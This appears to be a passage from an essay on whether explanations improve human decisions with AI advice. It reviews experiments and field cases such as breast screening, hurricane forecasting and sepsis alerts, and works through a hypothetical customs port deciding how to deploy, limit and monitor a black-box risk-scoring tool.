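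The kind of explanation can affect users' decisions. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant region marked on the image, while others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked region diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the region made physicians more willing to accept good advice, but neither format protected them from bad advice. The study compared only these two formats, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without an explanation.

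The most favourable recent trial comes from dermatology. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust when diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, but did not improve their accuracy more than plain AI advice did. Their 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they examined 16 images of moles and melanomas. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with plain AI advice. The system named features that dermatologists themselves use and showed where they were in the image, so the dermatologists could check whether they were there. The gain is modest and 16 images are few, but most studies fail to find any gain over advice alone.

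Fluent text may be riskier. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from a language model, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Neither group saw the model's conclusions without its reasoning, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, a deployer should not assume that training will stop a model's errors from affecting users' decisions.

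### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept advice because they don't think the case through, changing when they see the advice might help more than improving the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt quick acceptance. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. In one design, they decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

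The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary advice and explanations, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A deployer that chose a design by surveying user satisfaction would therefore have rejected the ones that protected best against errors.

At the port, an analyst could record a provisional decision before the score appears. This would also give the customs service a continuous sample of its analysts' unaided judgments, but it takes time. In the vehicle-control experiments, accuracy did not improve when people merely chose whether to open the details, perhaps because they always saw the recommendation itself.

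Software could also vary the help it offers. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a system that learns by trial and error how to adapt its recommendations to each user. In tests with more than 1,000 people, this method led to more accurate decisions. Such a system needs feedback on which decisions were right, which the port gets only for containers it opens.

### Averages across many experiments

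Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the system provided explanations made no significant difference.

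An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that people given AI advice with explanations outperformed people without any AI, but did not outperform people given the advice alone.

These averages cover very different explanations, tasks and participants, so a particular explanation may still work, as the dermatology trial suggests. Researchers also measure results in too many ways for easy comparison. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 user studies and found that only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample. A supplier that promises better decisions should provide its own evidence, because most experiments have not found such an improvement.

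One reason teams fall short is that people count the same evidence twice. An analyst who is already suspicious of a low price may take a high score from the AI as independent confirmation, even though the low price caused the high score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the consequences mathematically. If people combined their own information with the AI's perfectly, they would always add something, and automating the decision would never be best. If they ignore the overlap, an AI above a certain level of ability decides better alone than the person does with its help. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the unaided person. The theory suggests that explanations could help by showing users how much of the advice rests on facts they have already considered. Few experiments test this.

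People can also rely on AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, but showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Online fact-checkers can look up most of what they need, whereas port staff would have to open a container to be sure, so the customs service should test this division of labour on its own records before adopting it.

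### Whether users can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people outperform the AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answer, which may explain the disappointing results. If software draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. Most explanations do not allow such a check. A list of influential words does not establish that a review is positive, and the formula behind an estimated apartment price does not establish what the apartment is worth.

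Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, put the emphasis on effort. In their view, people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit, and accept advice blindly when checking isn't worth it. A simplified version of this idea is that a person checks an answer if

(1 − p)L > k

where p is the chance that the answer is right, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one and k is the cost of a reliable check. In five studies with 731 people, the researchers used real mazes and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation easy to follow, because tracing a marked route took much less effort than solving the maze. On easy mazes they made little difference, since people could solve those unaided. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

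The two accounts agree about mazes, where an explanation both proves the answer and saves effort. They lead to different advice when an explanation proves nothing. According to the effort account, a deployer can still reduce over-reliance by raising the stakes or giving people more time, because they may then work out the answer themselves. Fok and Weld would reply that the explanation contributed nothing to that improvement. The experiments described above mostly support them on this point. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had strong professional reasons to take care, but the heat maps still did not give them a way to check the diagnosis.

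Users can often verify a reason for a conclusion but not the conclusion itself. At the port, an analyst can check "the weight does not match the declaration" in a few minutes on a second scale, and "the consignee changed on Tuesday" in seconds if the screen links to the amended document. Neither check establishes whether the container holds contraband. But an analyst who finds that the original scale was faulty learns that the score is unreliable, so Fok and Weld's criterion is too strict if it requires proof of the final answer. The criterion is still a good way to choose between explanations, because a reason linked to its evidence is more useful than a chart of contributions that the analyst can't check.

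An analyst may also use an explanation without verifying anything. During the strike, an analyst who knows that the route added 2 points can combine the score with outside news, even if neither the points nor the news is in doubt. Laboratory tasks rarely give participants information that the AI lacks, so they may underestimate this benefit. In its trial, the customs service should include cases where analysts have such information and report those results separately.

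### Where the 94% threshold comes from

The inequality also helps to interpret the 94% confidence threshold that Baber gives, in CREST's article on explanation, for accepting AI advice when there are no other sources. Baber's team obtained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many strategies in a simulated task and gradually settles on those that earn the most reward. The threshold is therefore the best policy for a simulated decision-maker, not an observation of human behaviour.

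Two papers on the article's reading list show how such models work. In *Automation reliability and decision strategy*, Acharya, Howes and colleagues (2018) modelled how people should search for information at different levels of automation reliability, and found that the best strategy changes with the level. In a related model of credit card fraud by Baber, Howes and two colleagues, a simulated analyst can look at up to nine pieces of information before blocking or allowing a payment. Each look takes time, and the penalty for a wrong decision is the time needed to do another case. The simulated analyst starts with no strategy and learns when to stop looking.

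Any threshold from such a model depends on the costs built into it. Suppose that checking a case yourself costs k and gives the right answer with probability q. Accepting the advice at once is better if

(1 − p)L < k + (1 − q)L, which means p > q − k/L

| Situation | q | k/L | Accept if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check, fairly expensive | 1.00 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Good check, cheaper | 0.97 | 0.03 | 94% |
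| Mediocre check | 0.85 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Perfect check, trivial next to the loss | 1.00 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| No way to check, so the person guesses | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

This is much simpler than the team's model, but it shows that 94% can follow from several sets of assumptions and that small changes to them can change the figure a lot. The last row also limits how we can read "in the absence of other sources". Someone who had only the recommendation, and faced equal losses from either kind of error, should accept any recommendation more likely to be right than wrong. A high threshold makes sense only if refusing leaves a better option open, such as examining the case further, or if one kind of error is much worse than the other.

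The calculation also works only if the confidence score is calibrated. A user who applied a 94% rule to the overconfident language models that Michael and colleagues tested would accept more errors than intended.

Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, show the danger of treating the threshold as advice. They gave 36 participants a financial fraud task, first alone and then with software that highlighted important sources of information. They told three groups that the software was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only the group told 100% systematically followed the suggestions. That group's median accuracy rose to 100%, while its decision time and the number of sources it consulted fell by half.

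The groups with a 90% or 80% reliable system relied on their own checking, roughly as a 94% rule would recommend, and ended up less accurate than the system. Their q was lower than they thought, which would have put the right threshold in the inequality below 90%. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but the result gives the customs service something specific to measure, which is how often analysts are right when they overrule the tool. Until the service knows this, it cannot say when they should overrule it.

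In *Drilling into dashboards*, a 2019 study of fraud analysis, participants adapted their decisions to the computer's stated confidence, though they opened extra windows of information even when they didn't need to. At the port, a figure specific to each container, such as how often containers with similar scores held contraband, would be more useful than a fixed threshold.

### What satisfaction and trust ratings leave out

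Asking analysts whether they like an explanation takes much less work than planting errors in hundreds of cases. Kim and colleagues found 30 qualities of explanations that researchers had evaluated with users, and they distinguish subjective measures, such as trust and satisfaction, from objective ones, such as accuracy and time. Subjective measures are still useful, because if analysts find a panel confusing or never open it, the service should know before it pays for a trial.

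Subjective ratings and proxy tasks are poor substitutes for testing users' decisions directly. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that participants' trust and preferences did not predict how well they decided. Neither did their results on a common proxy task, predicting the AI's output. That task is still useful for checking whether an explanation describes the model.

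Testers also can't tell whether a trust rating is too high or too low unless they know how good the advice was. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. A supplier could present higher trust as a benefit even if users were missing more of the tool's errors. In the example with 100 containers, analysts who had explanations accepted 92 answers instead of 78 and let through 16 errors instead of 10, and they would probably have reported more trust in the tool. If the port's survey shows rising trust, the first thing to check is how many of the planted errors the same analysts caught.

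## Deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring the system in use

Suppose the trial shows that analysts at the port decide better with the black box than without it, but nobody, including the supplier, can say how it arrives at its scores. The customs service then has to decide whether measured performance is enough to justify deploying it. That depends partly on how soon the service would notice if performance fell.

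### The case for putting accuracy first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, proof that a system works can matter more than an account of how it works. London thinks people who demand reasons from an expert are picturing someone like a structural engineer, who knows most of the causes that keep a bridge standing. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they still cannot say for certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured removing as much of the breast as possible because they believed a theory about how cancer returns, which trials later showed to be false.

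London wants regulators to restrict each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

The comparison with drugs is strong. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, treats it as the best objection to its advice. But a model's accuracy depends on records and practices that keep changing, whereas aspirin has the same effect this year as last year. For example, if the police stop searching fined importers' containers, test results from before the change no longer apply. Anyone who relies on a model because it has proved accurate therefore has to keep testing it, and London does ask for regular audits after deployment.

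London also reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. On this reading, the model was right that asthma patients had a low risk under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested it for that decision. This is a fair description, but it does not help a deployer much. Tests on past records would not have revealed the problem, and a trial that sent asthma patients home would have revealed it only by harming them. Reading the model's asthma term revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

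### Replies to London

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that patients benefit from an accurate system only if clinicians interpret its output well and act on it. They cite research in which people more readily rejected algorithms they found opaque. A less accurate model that staff use could do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Suppose the port's black box flags 16 of 20 containers that hold contraband and a readable model flags 15. If analysts wrongly dismiss a fifth of the black box's correct flags but a tenth of the readable model's, the port will find 12.8 of the 20 on average with the black box and 13.5 with the readable model.

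The two sides agree more than they seem to, because London also wants trials before deployment that measure effects on patients. Both should accept that a trial of staff working with the tool is better evidence than the tool's accuracy alone. They disagree mainly about what to presume before anyone has run such a trial.

*“Just” accuracy?* gives a different reply, arguing that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Accuracy trials cannot settle whether a procedure is fair. A patient who is refused a bed can reasonably ask why, and "the model is usually right" does not answer that. The same applies, with less at stake, to an importer whose goods are spoiling on the quay.

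Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, follow Maya Krishnan in dividing the demand for explanation into separate questions, including whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, whether anyone can detect discrimination, and whether a clinician who disagrees with the system can resolve the disagreement rationally. They accept that information about a system's reliability can help justify following or overriding it. They also think post-hoc explanations are useful despite being approximate, and cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black box alone.

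Accuracy figures and audits help with acceptance and discrimination, but they don't help an analyst who disagrees with the model about a diverted ship. How much users need to understand the system therefore depends on how often they know something the model doesn't. It may also depend on timing. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the need is likely to be high while developers are building and introducing a system.

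### Breast screening in Sweden

The best outcome evidence for an AI system in daily use comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a deep-learning system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

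In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists saw a risk score for every examination. For examinations scored 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, each with its own score, but nothing on the screen explained why an area was suspicious. They read the images first without the marks, then with them. The researchers withheld marks from lower-risk examinations because the marks might distract the radiologists or cause false alarms. Radiologists were told to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

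Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

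The last row was the main test because it mostly counts cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI procedure passed. An earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women found that the procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

These results support London, since women did at least as well without anyone explaining the scores. But the trial tested a whole procedure, in which a radiologist looked at every image and could check each mark against it. It did not test clearing low-scoring cases without a human reader, as the port had planned, or compare marks with fuller explanations. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) notes further limits, including that the trial covered one country and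 one round of screening, and that 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters also rely on AI models that give them no reasons. The US National Hurricane Center began using such models operationally in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists see a storm's predicted path and strength, and the model can generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a researcher at the University of Miami, who finds the lack of reasons "a little uncomfortable" because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right.

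The model's record has outweighed the discomfort. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to figures compiled by a former branch chief at the Center and reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), the model beat the Center's own forecasts of storm paths by as much as 30% at five days, up to 6 September 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how, in October, the model predicted three days ahead when Hurricane Isaias would reach land, to within a few hours. Two leading physics-based systems were at least a day late and too far west.

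A model's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Google DeepMind's model only matched the Center on storm strength, and during Isaias it did worse than the Center's blended forecast. A European AI model predicted paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple average of past storms. WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) suggests that this is because developers train such models to keep average error low, which smooths the forecast and can hide a sudden intensification. Even so, Google DeepMind's model helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa that year.

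Forecasters therefore do understand which model to use for what, which Zhou and Danks would call function-based intelligibility. The specialists combine several models, compare them with live data from aircraft and satellites, and smooth out sudden changes. For Hurricane Lowell, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the Center's. Lowry explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

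The evidence here is weaker than in the Swedish trial in one respect. It scores forecasts, and does not compare specialists who have the model with specialists who lack it. But it accumulates quickly, which is the main difference from the port:

| | Breast screening | Hurricanes | The port |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff see | A risk score, with marks on higher-risk images | Predicted paths and strengths from several models | A score, with reasons of uncertain quality |
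| What they can compare it with | The image itself | Other models, aircraft and satellite data | The declaration, telephone calls, police bulletins |
| When a missed case comes to light | Usually within two years, when the woman falls ill | Within days | Usually never |

The last row gives the strongest reason not to copy either case. A missed cancer eventually reaches a hospital and a storm reaches land somewhere, but nobody tells the port when smuggled goods get through, so it can learn what its tool misses only by opening containers at random.

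### Understanding built around the tool

Some organisations have introduced models that do not explain their outputs, and have made explanation part of the work around them. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, calculates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built the tool and describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), chose not to make it explain its scores because experts often disagree about what counts as sepsis, and doctors give the same standard treatment whatever the cause.

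A nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient, and the physician decides whether to treat. Only about one in five high-risk patients has or develops sepsis, a precision close to that of the port's tool. The nurse's filtering mattered because an earlier alert system at the hospital had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications.

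Before launch, the team ran the tool for three months without using it for patient care, while four clinicians who had helped design it learned how it behaved. The team presented the tool's failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. It also wrote a one-page sheet in the style of a drug label, warning that the model gives no reasons for high scores and that nobody tested it on patients in intensive care. The sheet tells staff to stop using the model if colleagues raise concerns or its performance deteriorates. A committee of nurses, physicians and managers met every month to deal with complaints.

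Staff may have trusted the scores too much at first, but they adjusted over time. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes the nurses' part in this. Nurses had to bring a computer's warning to busy physicians who outranked them, so they learned to read the patient's chart before calling and to choose when to call. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the telephone call let the physician question the warning, which a pop-up does not. This evidence is limited because Sendak and colleagues were describing their own project, and results from the clinical trial of its effect on patients were not yet available.

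Three other field studies show that such work does not happen everywhere. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer used the AI's results consistently in their final judgements. They had developed ways of relating the results to their own knowledge, such as re-examining the image for what the tool might have detected. In the other two departments, the tools made little difference to decisions.

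The most encouraging evidence that staff can catch errors comes from child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did better than participants in most laboratory trials, probably because they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score.

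Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed such screeners and watched them work. How much the screeners relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family, what they believed the tool could do and how much pressure they felt from managers to agree with it. The screeners also saw that the tool estimated long-term outcomes, while they had to judge whether a child was safe now. Pressure to agree could easily have suppressed the overrides that De-Arteaga and colleagues found so useful.

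In all these cases, users learned about the tool mainly from colleagues, training and experience. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al.) similarly found that engineers are the main users of explanations inside organisations. A deployer can therefore give explanation software to the people who maintain the model, and give analysts time for training and a way to contact the maintainers.

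### Accrediting systems centrally

Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors act on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory produces them, because regulators make sure the tests are reliable. Similarly, CETaS's 2024 study proposed a formal accreditation programme for the AI systems that British intelligence analysts use. Teams would then not have to check a model's security and robustness themselves, which few could do well.

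Accreditation suits properties that stay the same from one office to another, but it cannot cover local data or users' habits. A certificate should therefore name the version and the task, as London's proposal implies, and each team would still have to test the system on its own cases.

### The customs decision

The customs service has four options:

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
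| Deploy | Analysts do better with the tool on every common kind of container, and the service can measure what it misses |
| Deploy within limits | The gain holds for some goods or uses but not for others |
| Pilot | The results are good, but they come from other ports or from too few cases |
| Refuse | Analysts do no better with the tool, or the supplier will not allow tests, logs and a way to switch it off |

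Suppose the trial produced these shares of correct decisions:

| | Dry goods | Refrigerated goods |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 78% | 76% |
| Tool alone | 84% | 61% |
| Analysts with advice | 87% | 70% |
| Analysts with advice and explanations | 87% | 66% |

Analysts with the tool's advice did better on dry goods than the analysts or the tool alone, but the advice made them worse on refrigerated goods, and the explanations made them worse still. The decision to deploy therefore depends on seeing the results for each type of goods separately. If 90% of containers are dry, the averages are 77.8% without the tool and 85.3% with its advice, and anyone who saw only those figures would have deployed the tool for all goods.

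The service also has to give up its plan to clear low-scoring containers automatically. The supplier's instructions advise against it, and the port could not check the result. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of the cleared containers hold contraband, inspectors would have to open about 6,000 of them at random and find no contraband (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At half a day each, that would occupy one team for 3,000 working days.

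The service therefore deploys the tool within limits:

- The tool scores dry containers only.
- It can add containers to the analysts' queue, but cannot remove any that the port's previous selection rules would have put there.
- Analysts see the score, its inputs and a button that reruns it with one input changed. The supplier's explanations stay off the screen.
- Inspectors open some containers at random every week, including a larger share of the refrigerated ones.
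- A named manager can switch the tool off, and permission to use it expires after six months unless the service renews it.

Under these limits, analysts need to know that the black box is unreliable for refrigerated goods, but not how it works. They also need the rerun button to check whether a score depends on a diverted route.

If the only results had come from other ports, the service should have piloted the tool first. As at Duke, the tool would have run for three months without showing analysts its scores while they worked as before, and the service would then have compared the tool's scores with what inspectors found. If the tool's advice had made analysts worse on dry goods too, the service should have refused it, however accurate the tool was on its own.

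### What to watch afterwards

The *override rate*, the share of flags that analysts reject, is easy to record but hard to interpret. Because 85 of every 100 flags at the port are false alarms, a careful analyst should reject most flags. If the rate falls from 80% to 30% and inspections find no more contraband than before, analysts have probably stopped checking. If it rises to 98%, they may have stopped reading the flags, as the staff at Duke stopped reading the earlier pop-ups. A sudden rise for one route may only be due to a strike. The service should break the rate down by shift, goods and route, and open a random sample of the containers that analysts released against the tool's advice.

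The number of errors that staff catch is also ambiguous. If analysts reported twelve faulty scores in January and four in June, either the tool has improved or they are checking less carefully. The service can find out which by continuing to plant errors, as it did in the trial. If analysts still catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the tool has probably improved, but if they now catch only 3, their attention has slipped.

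Changes in the data can make a tool worse without any change in the software. Engineers often monitor them with the *population stability index*, which compares the share of cases in each category before (b) and now (a):

PSI = Σ (a − b) ln(a / b)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action. Suppose the port had deployed the tool for all goods, and refrigerated containers rose from 10% to 20% of traffic. The index would be 0.1 × ln 2 + (−0.1) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.08, too low to trigger an alarm. But the supplier's documentation gives recall of 90% for dry goods and 15% for refrigerated goods, so overall recall would fall from 75% to about 63%. Engineers should therefore set tighter limits for features where they know the tool is weak. They should also watch for blank fields and out-of-date price lists, and repeat the main tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Meszaros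 reports that developers now update AI weather models within months or even weeks, and a customs tool could change as often.

Logs will not show when staff can no longer say why a flag matters. Once a month, a supervisor could pick a few recent flags and ask the analyst what the tool had reacted to, what fact would have overturned the score and what the tool could not have known. "The system flagged it" is a poor answer from someone who signed the decision. One such answer may reflect a busy shift. If several analysts give it, the people who understood the tool have probably left, or training now covers only which buttons to press. The supervisor should also ask about any agreed exceptions. If the route condition is still suspended and nobody remembers the strike, the service has lost the common ground that justified the change, and someone should restore the condition that day.
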